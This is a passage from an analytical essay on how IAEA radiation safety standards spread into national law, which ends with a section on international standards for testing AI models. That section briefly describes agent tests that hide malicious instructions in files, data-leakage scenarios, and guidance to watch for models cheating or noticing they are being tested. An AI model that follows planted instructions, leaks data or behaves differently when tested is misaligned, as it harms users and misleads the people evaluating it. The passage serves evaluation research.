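The Joint Convention, a 1997 treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste, has a similar structure and also requires a legal framework and a regulatory body. It had 91 parties by mid-2025. It matters more for countries without reactors because it covers waste from all civilian uses. A hospital's old cobalt source, for example, falls under it once the country treats the source as waste.

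The Joint Convention also refers to the standards more explicitly. The preamble in the Centre for International Law's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (1997) names the 1996 Basic Safety Standards and the Agency's 1995 principles on waste. Article 4, on spent fuel, obliges parties to protect people under national legislation that has "due regard to internationally endorsed criteria and standards". A parliament would break this duty if it ignored the standards altogether, but probably not if it considered them and chose a different rule.

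Reporting under the Joint Convention is also a burden. In July 2024 the IAEA held a workshop online to help Benin, the Congo and Gabon with their first national reports, and another in Baghdad for Iraq. Countries may need help to meet even a treaty duty to report.

### Transport

Transport is the clearest case of IAEA standards becoming binding without technical assistance. The Agency's transport regulations are as voluntary as its other standards, but other bodies have built them into their own rules, as Tonhauser describes. The United Nations uses them in its recommendations on dangerous goods, and the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization use them in their rules for aircraft and ships. Two European agreements, ADR for roads and RID for railways, also use them, as does an agreement among the Mercosur countries of South America.

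Several of these texts are binding under treaties. The main convention on safety at sea makes the maritime code on dangerous goods mandatory, and the parties to ADR must apply its rules to international road journeys. The European Union then extended the road and rail rules to journeys within each member state.

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example orders a replacement cobalt source from abroad. The shipping line has to follow the maritime code's rules on packaging, labels and documents, even if the hospital's country has no radiation law and has never signed an assistance agreement. Ports on the way will probably refuse a package that does not comply. Protection weakens once a lorry collects the source at the dock. ADR applies in Europe, but in a country outside any such agreement the driver follows national rules, if they exist.

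Manufacturers and carriers want common transport rules so that every port accepts the same type of container and airline staff don't have to learn forty national systems. A dental X-ray machine stays in the clinic, so nobody abroad loses money if a country's rules for it are unusual. This difference probably explains why transport rules converged without much outside help, while hospital rules needed drafting missions and model texts.

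Revisions also spread by this route. In the twelve months to June 2025, the Commission on Safety Standards endorsed a new edition of the transport regulations for publication. Carriers do not have to follow the changes until the bodies responsible for air, sea, road and rail transport adopt them into their own texts.

### European law

The 1957 treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) gave it the power to set basic standards for radiation protection. Euratom issued its first standards in 1959, three years before the IAEA issued its first Basic Safety Standards. Both organisations relied on the International Commission on Radiological Protection, so their rules would have been similar even if neither had read the other's drafts.

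The European Commission co-sponsored the current Basic Safety Standards, which share their main dose limits with the EU's radiation protection directive. Unlike the standards, the directive has requirements that every member state must write into its own law by a deadline, and the Commission can take a state that fails to do so to the European Court of Justice. Ireland and Greece have signed the assistance agreement, but the directive would require them to adopt these dose limits even if they had not.

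The European Union has made a voluntary review compulsory. A 2009 directive on nuclear safety requires member states to assess their national framework at least once every ten years and to invite an international peer review. Malta wrote this requirement into national law, although it has no nuclear facilities. The IAEA still needs an invitation to send a team to Malta, but European law obliges Malta to issue that invitation.

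European law also imposes duties similar to those in the Vienna Declaration that the Convention's parties declined to make binding. In 2014 the European Union amended its nuclear safety directive to require that plants be designed and run to prevent accidents and avoid large releases of radioactivity. Sharing a court and a legislature allowed European states to accept a duty that the wider group of parties would not.

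European examples, including Estonia's new act, are therefore weak evidence for the effect of assistance. The same is true of countries that hope to join the Union, because they must adopt its rules before joining and many receive the Agency's help in the meantime.

### The Code of Conduct and the lenders

Governments also follow the standards under pressure from suppliers and lenders. The Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources covers the more dangerous sources, Categories 1 to 3 on a five-category scale. According to the IAEA, 153 member states had written to the Director General to support it by August 2025. Tonhauser notes that the Agency's codes of conduct, like its safety conventions, draw on its technical standards.

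Much of the pressure to follow the Code comes from trade, because a country that expects exporters to check on it has a reason to write the letter and set up a licensing system. Before shipping, an exporter can consult the Agency's public list of which states have made the commitment, named a contact for imports and exports, and shared their answers to a questionnaire on their controls. The pressure doesn't extend to X-ray machines, which contain no radioactive source.

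Lenders are a newer influence. In June 2025 the World Bank's board agreed to return to nuclear energy, having previously financed only one nuclear power plant, in Italy in 1959. The Bank makes alignment with the IAEA's safety standards a condition of its support. It has little nuclear expertise of its own, so an existing international standard is useful to it. A finance ministry will find it harder to ignore a lender's condition than a review team's recommendation.

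The condition may matter a great deal for countries planning their first reactors, but it cannot explain laws they passed before 2025. It would also do little to influence a country that uses radiation only in medicine and industry and does not want a loan for a power plant.

### Tonhauser's comparison, updated

Tonhauser based his claim that non-binding texts can do better than treaties on a count that left out the states already in the Convention by 2003, and the totals are closer when those states are included.

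| | Code of Conduct | Convention on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 2003 | 1994 |
| Tonhauser's count, 2003 to 2009 | 94 states | 10 new parties |
| Latest total | 153 (August 2025) | 98, including Euratom (April 2026) |
| Act required | A letter to the Director General | Ratification or an equivalent step |
| Activity covered | Dangerous radioactive sources | Nuclear power plants |

The Code still has many more supporters than the Convention, which has gained an average of about three parties a year since it opened. The Code gained about 17 states a year up to Tonhauser's count and fewer than four a year afterwards, which suggests that the easy commitments came early.

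The Code's total is best compared with the Agency's whole membership, and the Convention's with the number of countries that have nuclear power plants. The Code's 153 states are 85 percent of the Agency's 180 members. The Convention did better, with 37 of the 38 countries that have plants. Iran, which runs a reactor at Bushehr, appears to be the only one that has not joined.

Tonhauser's second example is not much stronger. He noted that 47 states had joined the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, apparently over the same period. The treaty dates from 1979, so that figure leaves out the states that joined in its first 24 years.

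The evidence supports his claim better on speed than on depth. The failed Swiss amendment supports the point about speed, since the parties agreed on a declaration within days of giving up on a binding rule. But the Convention at least obliges its parties to report, so outsiders know that 13 of them did not. A state that wrote a letter about the Code in 2005 and did nothing afterwards would still count among the 153.

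### What the other routes leave to assistance

How much of the standards' adoption can be attributed to technical assistance, after these other routes are accounted for, depends on the country and the activity. The table compares a country outside Europe that receives no assistance with a member of the European Union.

| Activity | Outside Europe, without assistance | In the European Union |
|---|---|---|
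| Running a power plant | Convention on Nuclear Safety, if the state has joined | The Convention and the nuclear safety directive |
| Carrying a source by sea or air | Maritime and aviation rules | The same rules |
| Carrying it by road | National law, or a regional agreement such as Mercosur's | ADR |
| Importing a dangerous source | The Code, by political commitment | The Code and European law |
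| Disposing of an old source | Joint Convention, if the state has joined | The Joint Convention and European law |
| Limiting an X-ray technician's dose | National law | The radiation protection directive |

An older treaty, the International Labour Organization's Radiation Protection Convention of 1960, covers technicians. About 50 states have ratified it. It requires governments to set dose limits for workers and keep them under review as knowledge improves, but like the Convention on Nuclear Safety, it lets each government choose the numerical limits.

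The case that technical assistance brought the standards into national law is strongest in the last row. For a country in Africa, the Caribbean or the Pacific with a few hospitals and no reactor, most of the radiation rules it needs are a 20-millisievert limit for medical staff, a licensing scheme for X-ray machines and a form for inspecting them. No treaty or lender supplies these. Its government could still have copied them from a neighbour or a former colonial power, or directly from the Agency's publications. But by 2009 the Agency had helped more than 100 member states draft national legislation, according to Tonhauser, so in many cases the Agency's lawyers will have seen the text.

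## How far national laws and practice follow the standards

A country can follow the standards in three ways: its law can match them, its regulatory body can have the staff and powers to apply that law, and its hospitals and factories can keep doses low and radioactive sources under control. Each needs its own evidence. The IAEA has collected plenty of evidence on laws, less on regulators and very little on doses and accidents.

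The best figures come from the Model Project on Upgrading Radiation Protection Infrastructure, a technical cooperation project that began in 1994 and ran for about ten years.

### Why the Model Project began

Between 1984 and 1994, IAEA advisory teams visited 64 countries, about four-fifths of those receiving assistance at the time. They assessed each country's radiation safety arrangements, briefed senior officials and sent recommendations. Governments often did not act on the recommendations, the IAEA official Paulo Barretto reported in *National Infrastructures for Radiation Safety*, the IAEA's proceedings of a 2003 conference in Rabat.

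In 1993 the IAEA surveyed the countries in its assistance programme and found that at least 52 lacked adequate radiation protection. Advisory teams had visited most of them, but their advice and the safety clause in the assistance agreement had not been enough to bring protection up to an adequate level.

Two consultants then designed a different approach. The Agency would agree a plan lasting several years with each government instead of waiting for requests. The government would formally commit to a schedule and a budget, and appoint a coordinator with real authority. The Agency would assign full-time managers, and would refuse new projects involving radiation to any country whose safety arrangements were inadequate for the uses of radiation it already had.

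This last change gave the plan some force, because a health ministry that ignored it could lose its next cancer machine.

The Agency had first expected to help five or six countries a year, but the survey led it to take on all 52 at once. Other countries asked to join, and by September 2004 there were 91. The IAEA says the project cost $43.3 million over ten years, or less than half a million dollars per country.

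Staff measured progress against five milestones:

- a law, regulations and a regulatory body, with a working system for licensing, inspection and enforcement and an inventory of radiation sources
- control of workers' doses
- control of patients' doses in X-ray diagnosis, radiotherapy and nuclear medicine
- protection of the public, including waste management and environmental monitoring
- plans and equipment for emergencies

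### What the original 52 countries achieved

Barretto's paper gives the percentage of the original 52 countries that had each element in place in three different years:

| Element | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 67 | 77 | 88 |
| Regulations | 36 | 42 | 71 |
| Regulatory body | 65 | 77 | 85 |
| System of notification, authorisation, inspection and enforcement | 33 | 50 | 63 |
| Dose monitoring of individual workers | 63 | 79 | 85 |
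| Workplace monitoring | 50 | 56 | 58 |
| Control of patients' doses in radiotherapy | 44 | 52 | 55 |
| Control of patients' doses in X-ray diagnosis | 15 | 27 | 35 |
| Waste management | 13 | 19 | 30 |
| Emergency plan | 13 | 19 | 30 |

In 2003, 46 countries had a law but only 33 had a complete system for applying it, so at least 13 had a law they could not yet fully enforce. The gap between the shares of countries with a law and with a complete system narrowed from 34 percentage points in 1999 to 25 in 2003, which suggests that regulators were slowly catching up with the laws. The equivalent gap for X-ray diagnosis barely changed, from 52 points in 1999 to 53 in 2003.

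This is partly because the Agency only began or stepped up most of its work on patients, waste and emergencies in January 2000. But controlling patients' doses also depends on the daily work of radiographers and physicists, which a ministry cannot arrange by decree. Emergency planning was especially uneven. In 2003, none of the 17 African countries had a working national emergency plan, while seven of the 11 European countries did.

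Barretto concluded that progress had reached a plateau and that the project should end in 2004. The figures support him on workplace monitoring, which rose by only two points between 2001 and 2003, but not on regulations, which rose by 29. Many countries were probably just slow. According to the IAEA, they took six years on average to reach the first milestone, a year longer than the whole project was meant to last. Elections brought in new ministers who knew nothing about the project, and wars stopped work in some countries.

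By June 2004 the Agency could assess 87 countries. Mrabit, O'Donnell and Nogueira de Oliveira, who worked for the Agency, reported in *A Proactive Approach for Improving Radiation Safety* that more than 80 percent had a law that complied with the Basic Safety Standards or were close to passing one. Only 65 percent had an effectively independent regulator with adequate powers, 60 percent had enough qualified staff to run it, and a little over half had a working inspection system. Mrabit and colleagues called this much lower than expected and blamed slow legislatures, tight budgets that drove qualified staff away, and ministries with overlapping responsibilities.

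In November 2004 the Agency counted 48 of the 87 countries, or 55 percent, as meeting the essential requirements for both a regulatory system and the control of workers' radiation doses. The share was 40 percent in Africa and 68 percent in Europe.

### What the milestones leave out

Even the best result in the table does not guarantee safe practice, because a hospital can make a serious mistake in a country that has a national programme for radiotherapy patients. Panama joined the project in 1996. In 2000 and 2001, staff at its national cancer institute changed how they entered data on shielding blocks into the treatment-planning software. The software then calculated treatment times that were too long, and 28 patients received too much radiation. A manual check of the times would have caught the error.

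Barretto listed serious accidents during the project in Bolivia, Costa Rica, Georgia, Ghana, Panama and Thailand. The list can't show whether the project made accidents more or less common, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed before it began, and a country with a new regulator will probably discover more of its accidents. Average doses to workers or the number of sources lost per year would be better measures, but the milestones did not include them.

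The Agency also seems to have counted laws as working regulatory systems. In a 1999 article it announced that about 70 percent of participating states had achieved at least the first milestone, which included a working system of licensing and inspection. Regional figures in the same article imply that only about half had such a system, and the table above puts the share at 33 percent for that year. About two-thirds had a law in effect, which is close to the announced figure. Barretto wrote both the 1999 article and the Rabat paper, so even someone close to the project could treat a law as a working system.

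Nearly all these figures come from Agency staff describing their own project. The main outside check was a series of peer reviews between 1999 and 2003, in which teams that included international experts visited 50 of the countries. The results drew on these teams' assessments, which is a good reason to take the figures seriously, though the teams reviewed only countries that asked for it.

In 2003 the Agency tried to make its judgements more precise by grading each element of a country's system from 0 to 3. Grades 1 and 2 both mean that the country partially meets the criterion, but grade 2 also means that it is carrying out an action plan. A country could therefore move from grade 1 to grade 2 by starting to carry out a plan, before its inspectors had visited any more hospitals.

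### National profiles in RASIMS

The Agency now keeps its information on national systems in an online database, the Radiation Safety Information Management System (RASIMS), which is mainly for countries that receive assistance. According to the IAEA's *Radiation Safety Information Management System (RASIMS)*, officials in each country enter the information, a coordinator appointed by their government endorses it, and an IAEA technical officer reviews it. The database covers largely the same subjects as the old milestones, plus transport and training. Users can see only their own country's data. The Agency consults this information when it plans assistance and before it buys any radiation source for a country.

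In its 2025 safety review, the IAEA reported that 88 of the 112 member states with a published profile (79 percent) had a regulatory infrastructure for radiation safety at a "satisfactory", "good" or "very good" level of compliance with the standards. Twelve states had improved their profiles in a year. The 2004 figure was 55 percent, but it covered different countries and used different criteria, so the two figures do not establish a trend. The 2025 figure also covers only the regulatory system, so a country could be rated satisfactory and still have poor control of patients' doses.

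An IAEA safety review prepared for the 2019 General Conference reported that most states were making good or substantial progress. A very weak country can make substantial progress and still be weak, so this finding cannot be compared with later measures of how strong or weak countries are.

Governments report these figures themselves, and their incentives can bias them. A government that wants a cobalt source has a reason to describe its system generously, because the Agency will check the profile before buying the source. A regulator that wants training or instruments has a reason to admit its weaknesses. These biases run in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The Agency's officer does check the profiles, but mostly from documents. For a 2026 workshop, the IAEA expected coordinators to complete their profiles and upload supporting evidence, which should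 help, although it is much easier to upload an act than to prove that inspections happen.

The profiles are therefore most reliable on whether a law exists, less so on whether the regulator has enough competent staff, and least so on what happens in a treatment room. The ratings of the 24 countries below "satisfactory" are probably more believable than those of the 88 above it, since few governments would choose to look unsafe to the organisation that supplies their equipment.

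Review missions by foreign regulators are less favorable. The Agency's analysis of its 2024 reviews found that regulators had trouble coordinating with other authorities, planning their staffing over the long term and documenting their procedures. Some lacked adequate regulations on the doses of workers and patients. Other advisory missions still recommend making regulators more independent, and many authorities struggle to train replacements for retiring staff. Governments have to invite a review, so these weaknesses are likely to be more common in countries that have not had one. Mrabit and colleagues reported very similar problems in 2004.

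### Togo and El Salvador

Togo passed an act on the safe and peaceful use of nuclear energy in June 2020. According to Benin Web TV's *Togo* (2026), the act provided for a national authority for nuclear safety and security. In January 2025 the government set up a commission to coordinate its programmes for using nuclear technology. In May 2026 the government was still giving instructions to speed up the launch of the safety authority. Togo therefore had a body to coordinate the use of nuclear technology before it had a fully working regulator.

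On 9 June 2026 Togo's National Assembly voted unanimously to join four nuclear conventions, covering power plant safety, spent fuel and waste, accident notification, and assistance after accidents. This adds to the country's legal commitments, and its authority will need staff to meet them. The act itself may be good. On the evidence so far, Togo has achieved the first of the three outcomes and is working on the second.

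El Salvador had no radiation regulator in February 1989, when three workers entered the radiation room of a sterilisation plant near San Salvador while its cobalt source was exposed. One of them later died. Mroz and colleagues list the accident among those that resulted from inadequate regulation. El Salvador joined the Model Project in 1996. By 2003, nine of the ten Latin American countries in the original group had a law and nine had a regulatory body, so El Salvador very probably had both.

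El Salvador has since begun rebuilding its regulatory system as it considers nuclear power. It joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 2024, although it has no nuclear power plant, and has recently passed a new nuclear act and created a new regulator. Its earlier arrangement was adequate for hospitals and a few factories, but evidently not for a reactor. A country can reach a milestone and still have to rebuild its system 20 years later to take on a more dangerous activity.

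### The United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands

The United Arab Emirates seems at first to have adopted the standards by choice. After deciding to build nuclear power plants, it passed a nuclear law in 2009 and used it to set up a regulator. The regulator hired experienced staff from abroad, including its first director general, William Travers, who had been a senior official at the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Few governments can afford to staff a new regulator this way.

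But the Emirates had also joined the Model Project in 1996 and has signed the assistance agreement, so it belongs in both groups. The IAEA's help may have contributed to the 2009 law.

Even with money, the United Arab Emirates did not meet every standard at once. In 2015 the IAEA's Occupational Radiation Protection Appraisal Service reviewed how the country protected workers from radiation and made a list of recommendations. A team of seven foreign reviewers returned in 2022 and found significant improvements, according to Gulf Today's *IAEA experts conclude UAE made significant improvements towards occupational radiation protection* (2022). The country's regulators now review others, and both the Emirates and the Netherlands supplied experts for a mission to China, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*.

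The Netherlands has had a nuclear energy act since 1963 and must follow European law on dose limits and nuclear safety. Where European law left details open, the Dutch government voluntarily adapted many IAEA codes and guides into national nuclear safety rules for its power reactors. It then attached these rules to the licence of the Borssele plant, which made recommendations that the IAEA had written with "should" enforceable there. The Dutch had engineers who could decide which guides suited the plant and change the rest.

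The effect of assistance is hard to isolate by comparing the two pairs of countries. The Emirates and the Netherlands are rich and have power reactors, while Togo and El Salvador have much less money and no reactors. If regulators work better in Abu Dhabi and The Hague than in Lomé, the most likely explanation is that they have more staff. Their better performance would not show that adopting the standards voluntarily produces better results than adopting them with help.

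### Did assistance cause the change?

The strongest evidence for the effect of assistance comes from comparing the IAEA's advisory missions of 1984 to 1994 with its later Model Project, which covered many of the same countries. During the missions the Agency offered advice, training and equipment, but 52 countries still lacked adequate systems at the end of that period. The Model Project added a formal commitment, a schedule and a condition on future projects, and laws and regulators spread. Barretto claimed that the project had achieved more in ten years than the Agency had in the previous 40. Mostafa Bahran, who represented Yemen's atomic energy commission at the Rabat conference, said that his country had no radiation protection infrastructure before it joined the project in 1996.

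The comparison is seriously limited, however, because the table of results has no figures from before 1999, three years after most countries joined the project. Some of the laws in force in 1999 may have been older than the project. The 1993 survey found that national systems were inadequate, but it did not find that countries had no laws.

Other things changed in those years. The Agency issued much more detailed Basic Safety Standards in 1996. States that had left the Soviet Union needed new laws on almost everything. Of the 11 European countries in the group, four (Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) joined the European Union in 2004 and had to adopt its radiation rules. Europe's high scores are partly a result of this.

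The effect of assistance is hard to measure because almost no similar countries went without it. The Agency invited every member state with known weaknesses to take part, so those left out mostly had better systems already, and countries outside the IAEA supplied no comparable data. Comparing assisted and unassisted member states would make assistance look harmful, because the assisted ones started in worse condition. A before-and-after comparison of assisted countries alone overstates the project's effect, because some of the changes had other causes.

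The countries that joined in 2001 are a poor comparison group for the original 52, which joined in 1996. Mrabit and colleagues describe some of the later entrants as apparently more developed and others as new members of the Agency that still needed the basics. Choosing the order of entry by lot would have given the Agency much better evidence, but it would have been hard to tell a country with unguarded sources to wait five years for the sake of a study.

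The project probably sped up the passing of laws and the creation of regulators, though how much is much less certain. It may well have made hospitals safer, but there is no good evidence that it did.

### Four reasons why governments copy rules

Political scientists and sociologists have studied why similar policies appear in many countries at about the same time. Frank Dobbin, Beth Simmons and Geoffrey Garrett (2007) reviewed this research in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* and sorted the explanations into four groups. They had economic and social policies in mind, but each explanation makes a prediction about radiation law:

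| Explanation | Why a government adopts the standards | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | A supplier, lender or agency makes help depend on it | Laws appear shortly before equipment arrives, and effort falls afterwards |
| Competition | Rivals for trade or investment have adopted them | Countries that want reactors or foreign partners move first |
| Learning | Officials see that the rules prevent harm | Changes follow accidents or neighbours' experience, and drafters adapt the text |
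| Imitation | Officials think that a modern state ought to have such laws | Countries adopt rules for activities they do not have, in very similar words |

Pressure is an explanation that fits the Model Project well, since the IAEA made the supply of radiation sources conditional on adequate safety and linked its peer reviews directly to that condition. The order in which countries made progress also fits, since a law is the easiest thing to show someone deciding whether to ship a machine. Controls on radiotherapy, which often uses a powerful source, also spread further than controls on X-ray diagnosis, which uses none. But the IAEA gave radiotherapy priority because mistakes there can kill patients, so we would expect the same pattern if countries were learning rather than responding to pressure.

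Competition probably explains a good deal in the Emirates, which needed foreign companies and governments to trust its reactor programme, but it explains very little about dental X-rays.

The evidence for learning is mixed. The Agency reported in its *Bulletin* in 2006 that states outside the project asked to join when they saw how their neighbours benefited. Officials may have learned that the rules protected patients, or only that countries with the rules received machines. El Salvador joined the project seven years after its fatal accident. It was coming out of a civil war for part of that time, but seven years is still slow if the accident was the main motive.

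Togo's parliament voted to join a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants, although the country has no reactors. Imitation could explain why such countries join, but so could the benefits they expect. Togo hopes to have nuclear power one day, and its government expects the conventions to make technical cooperation easier to obtain.

A government can have all these motives at once, and any of them can lead to the same act on the same date. The explanations differ most in what should happen after the equipment arrives. Inspections should become rarer if pressure was the main cause, but officials should keep funding them if they learned that inspections prevent accidents. An outsider cannot test this because it requires delivery and inspection dates for each country, and the Agency's published figures group countries together and do not record when equipment arrived.

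### Borrowed laws and regulators in name only

Research on borrowed law gives some reason to expect a gap between text and practice. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard compared the legal institutions of 49 countries, some of which had developed their own formal legal systems while others had taken them from abroad. They assessed how well the institutions worked using measures such as court efficiency, corruption and the risk that a government would seize property. Countries that had adapted foreign law to local conditions, or whose people already knew its basic principles, had more effective institutions than countries that had received it without either advantage. How a country received its law mattered more than whether the law was originally English, French or German.

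The finding by Berkowitz and colleagues supports the IAEA's preference for model texts that each country adapts. They studied whole legal systems, many of them imposed by colonial powers, so the finding applies less directly to dose limits than to inspection. An inspector who closes a clinic needs a court that will uphold the order and a minister who will not reverse it as a favor to a friend, and a nuclear act alone cannot provide either.

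Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock argue in *Building State Capability* (2017) that governments receiving development assistance can gain money and approval by adopting the outward form of a successful institution without its function. They call this "isomorphic mimicry", a term from biology, where a harmless snake can gain protection by looking like a venomous one. A country can pass an act, name a regulator and print licence forms while almost nothing changes in its hospitals. Donors may then reward these steps as progress, which reduces the pressure to make the institution work.

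Andrews and colleagues also warn against giving a weak organisation too many tasks too early. A regulator with three inspectors that must supervise every dental clinic, report under four conventions and prepare for a nuclear power plant may do none of these well.

Their argument fits parts of the Model Project well. The Agency rewarded countries for meeting milestones, the most visible of which was a law. In 2003, a quarter of the 52 countries had a law without a full system to apply it. Barretto himself complained that enforcement of the rule on government commitment had weakened over time.

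A country that has passed a law but lacks a working regulatory system may only be partway through the work, because inspectors can do little without legal powers and the law has to come early. The gap between laws and regulatory systems narrowed from 1999 to 2003, which supports this. So does Lithuania's experience. The country lacked equipment and trained staff when it left the Soviet Union in 1991, began an action plan with the IAEA in 1995 and passed its main laws a few years later. A review team recently called its regulation of nuclear and radiation safety robust, according to *IAEA mission says Lithuania committed to continuous improvement*, a statement from VATESI, the country's own nuclear inspectorate. But Lithuania also had a large nuclear power plant to supervise and European law to follow, and a country with neither is under less pressure to go beyond passing a law.

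The disagreement is about how long a country stays in the stage where it has a law but no working regulator. Togo has been in that stage for six years, which is about the average time the Model Project recorded for completing the first milestone, so it would be premature to say that Togo's authority exists only on paper. It would be fairer to ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work, such as a dated list of last year's inspections and their findings.

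## AI evaluation standards and the bodies now spreading AI norms

The IAEA could write a 20-millisievert limit into its standards because laboratories agree on what a millisievert is. AI evaluation has no comparable unit yet. A tester gives a model a set of tasks, marks the answers and reports a result, usually a percentage, which depends on choices the tester made. An evaluation standard would settle some of these choices in advance and require the tester to disclose the others.

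### What a tester has to decide

The hardest choice is what to measure. A government that wants to know whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon can test it with biology exam questions, which are inexpensive and can be marked by computer. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in this respect, while a model that passes may still be of no use to an amateur in a laboratory. A standard cannot remove this problem, but it can require testers to state beforehand which ability the test measures and how that ability relates to the harm.

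Testers also decide how hard to try to draw out a model's ability, which they call elicitation. They can rewrite the instructions, let the model reason for longer or give it more attempts. The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. If a model solves a hacking task one time in five, a tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, while a tester who allows ten and counts any success has an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of recording a pass. The right rule depends on how the model will be used. A hacker can easily try again, but a pharmacy that uses a model to check a prescription needs the first answer to be correct.

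Too much adjustment causes a different error, because a tester who rewrites the instructions until the score rises may only have found wording that suits those particular questions. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of government institutes, recommends that testers start by tuning on 70 to 80 percent of the questions and keep the rest unseen for the final score. The final score is then less precise because it is based on fewer questions. If a model's true score is near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 7 points either way with 200 questions, and about 14 with the 50 left after tuning on the other 150. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and accepts that a tester with a very large set of questions can tune on a smaller share.

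Test results also depend on the tester's access to the model. Companies train or filter their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who has only the public version and gets a refusal learns about the safeguard but little about what the model could do without it. The Network wants testers to record whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. But its guidance is addressed to testers and gives them no right to demand a version without safeguards from a company.

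The report should then give enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. The Network's list includes the model version, the company whose servers ran it, the prompts, the settings and full logs of the model's answers. The company matters because it may, for example, compress a model to save money, and the compressed version can perform worse despite having the same name.

### Two institutes test the same models

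In 2026 the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes ran the same test on the same three models, each using its own software. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The institutes tested whether AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and act over several steps, leak confidential information during ordinary office work. In one task, the agent schedules a meeting with another company and sends everyone a summary of the previous meeting, working from notes that mention a possible lawsuit against that company. It has to get the date, guests and summary right, and remind its own side about the lawsuit without revealing it to the other side.

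Both institutes used the same twelve scenarios and marking criteria, the same AI model as judge, and ten runs per scenario for each model. They built separate systems to see whether this affected the findings. The results below are for the six scenarios that Singapore designed, with 60 runs for each model.

| | Singapore's system | Korea's system |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent reaches the simulated user | They take turns in a conversation | The agent has to call a tool to ask a question |
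| Limit on each run | 60 steps | 150 messages |
| Model A, runs with the whole task correct | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Model C | 50.0% | 43.3% |

Model B came first in Singapore's runs and last in Korea's. It met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, so the gap was in whether it could finish the work. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about once in a hundred comparisons. The cause is unclear because the two systems differed in several ways. One possibility is that in Korea's system, an agent that did not ask the user for missing details had to work without them.

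This was also the largest disagreement on the share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety. Baek and colleagues report that share for three models on two sets of scenarios, and in five of the six comparisons the institutes were less than 5 points apart. Some of the remaining difference came from reporting. Singapore left out 17 runs of the Korean scenarios that hit its limit, and Korea had none to leave out. On those scenarios, Model B scored 36.4 percent in Singapore and 31.7 percent in Korea. If Singapore had counted the unfinished runs as failures, its figure would have been 33.3 percent.

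Identical criteria were evidently not enough for a government to approve or reject a model based on one score, even though both testers were competent and used the same questions. A standard would also have to specify how the agent reaches the user, when to stop a run and how to count runs that never finish.

### The Network and its joint exercises

Governments set up the group behind the guidance in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the group took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom also became its coordinator. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

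The new name drops the word "safety". The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2026, NIST (2026) promised that the center would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, so at least one government treats choosing methods as a matter of national advantage as well as science.

The members learn from each other mainly by running tests together. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes it as an attempt to build a shared way of testing. The third exercise dealt with agents, with Singapore leading the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the United Kingdom the part on cybersecurity.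 The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fraud and leakage tests worked. The institutes took most of their tasks from public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or were vague enough that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person. The institutes translated the 156 tasks and the simulated tools from English into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Two models attempted every task in each language. Two other models judged the results, and human annotators checked them.

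The larger model passed between 33 and 57 percent of its tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 percent. These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks failed for technical reasons. With 156 tasks run once each, the pass rates also have a margin of error of up to about 8 points either way, so only the larger differences between languages are likely to be meaningful.

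The more useful result was how often the judges disagreed with the human annotators. The better judge disagreed on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually too lenient. In one task, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Humans also disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. That disagreement was about ethics as much as method, and countries could reasonably settle it differently. Seah and colleagues recommend that institutes agree on such cases before a test starts.

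### What the members have agreed

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists eight points of consensus from the San Diego meeting. Members agreed, for example, that testers should state their objective in advance, give enough detail for others to repeat the test, estimate uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. They left open how much testers should publish, what to do first when money is short, and how strict a reporting template should be. The points are sensible but so general that two testers could follow all eight and still get different scores.

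The July 2026 guidance, the Network's first, is much more specific. The members completed it around a meeting in Seoul and intend it for third-party evaluators, independent testers who assess models for governments and businesses. Besides its rules on tuning and logs, it recommends checking an AI judge against human markers on a sample of answers, running each question several times, and reading transcripts to catch cheating, such as looking up answers online. It also recommends reporting any sign that a model has noticed it is in a test, since the model may behave differently in real use.

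The guidance has a narrow scope, however. It covers automated tests that use existing sets of questions, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what it leaves out:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of agents
- assessments that need an expert in the field
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
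- studies of how much a model helps a person do something
- open-world evaluations, an emerging field
- the design of new tests and the interpretation of results

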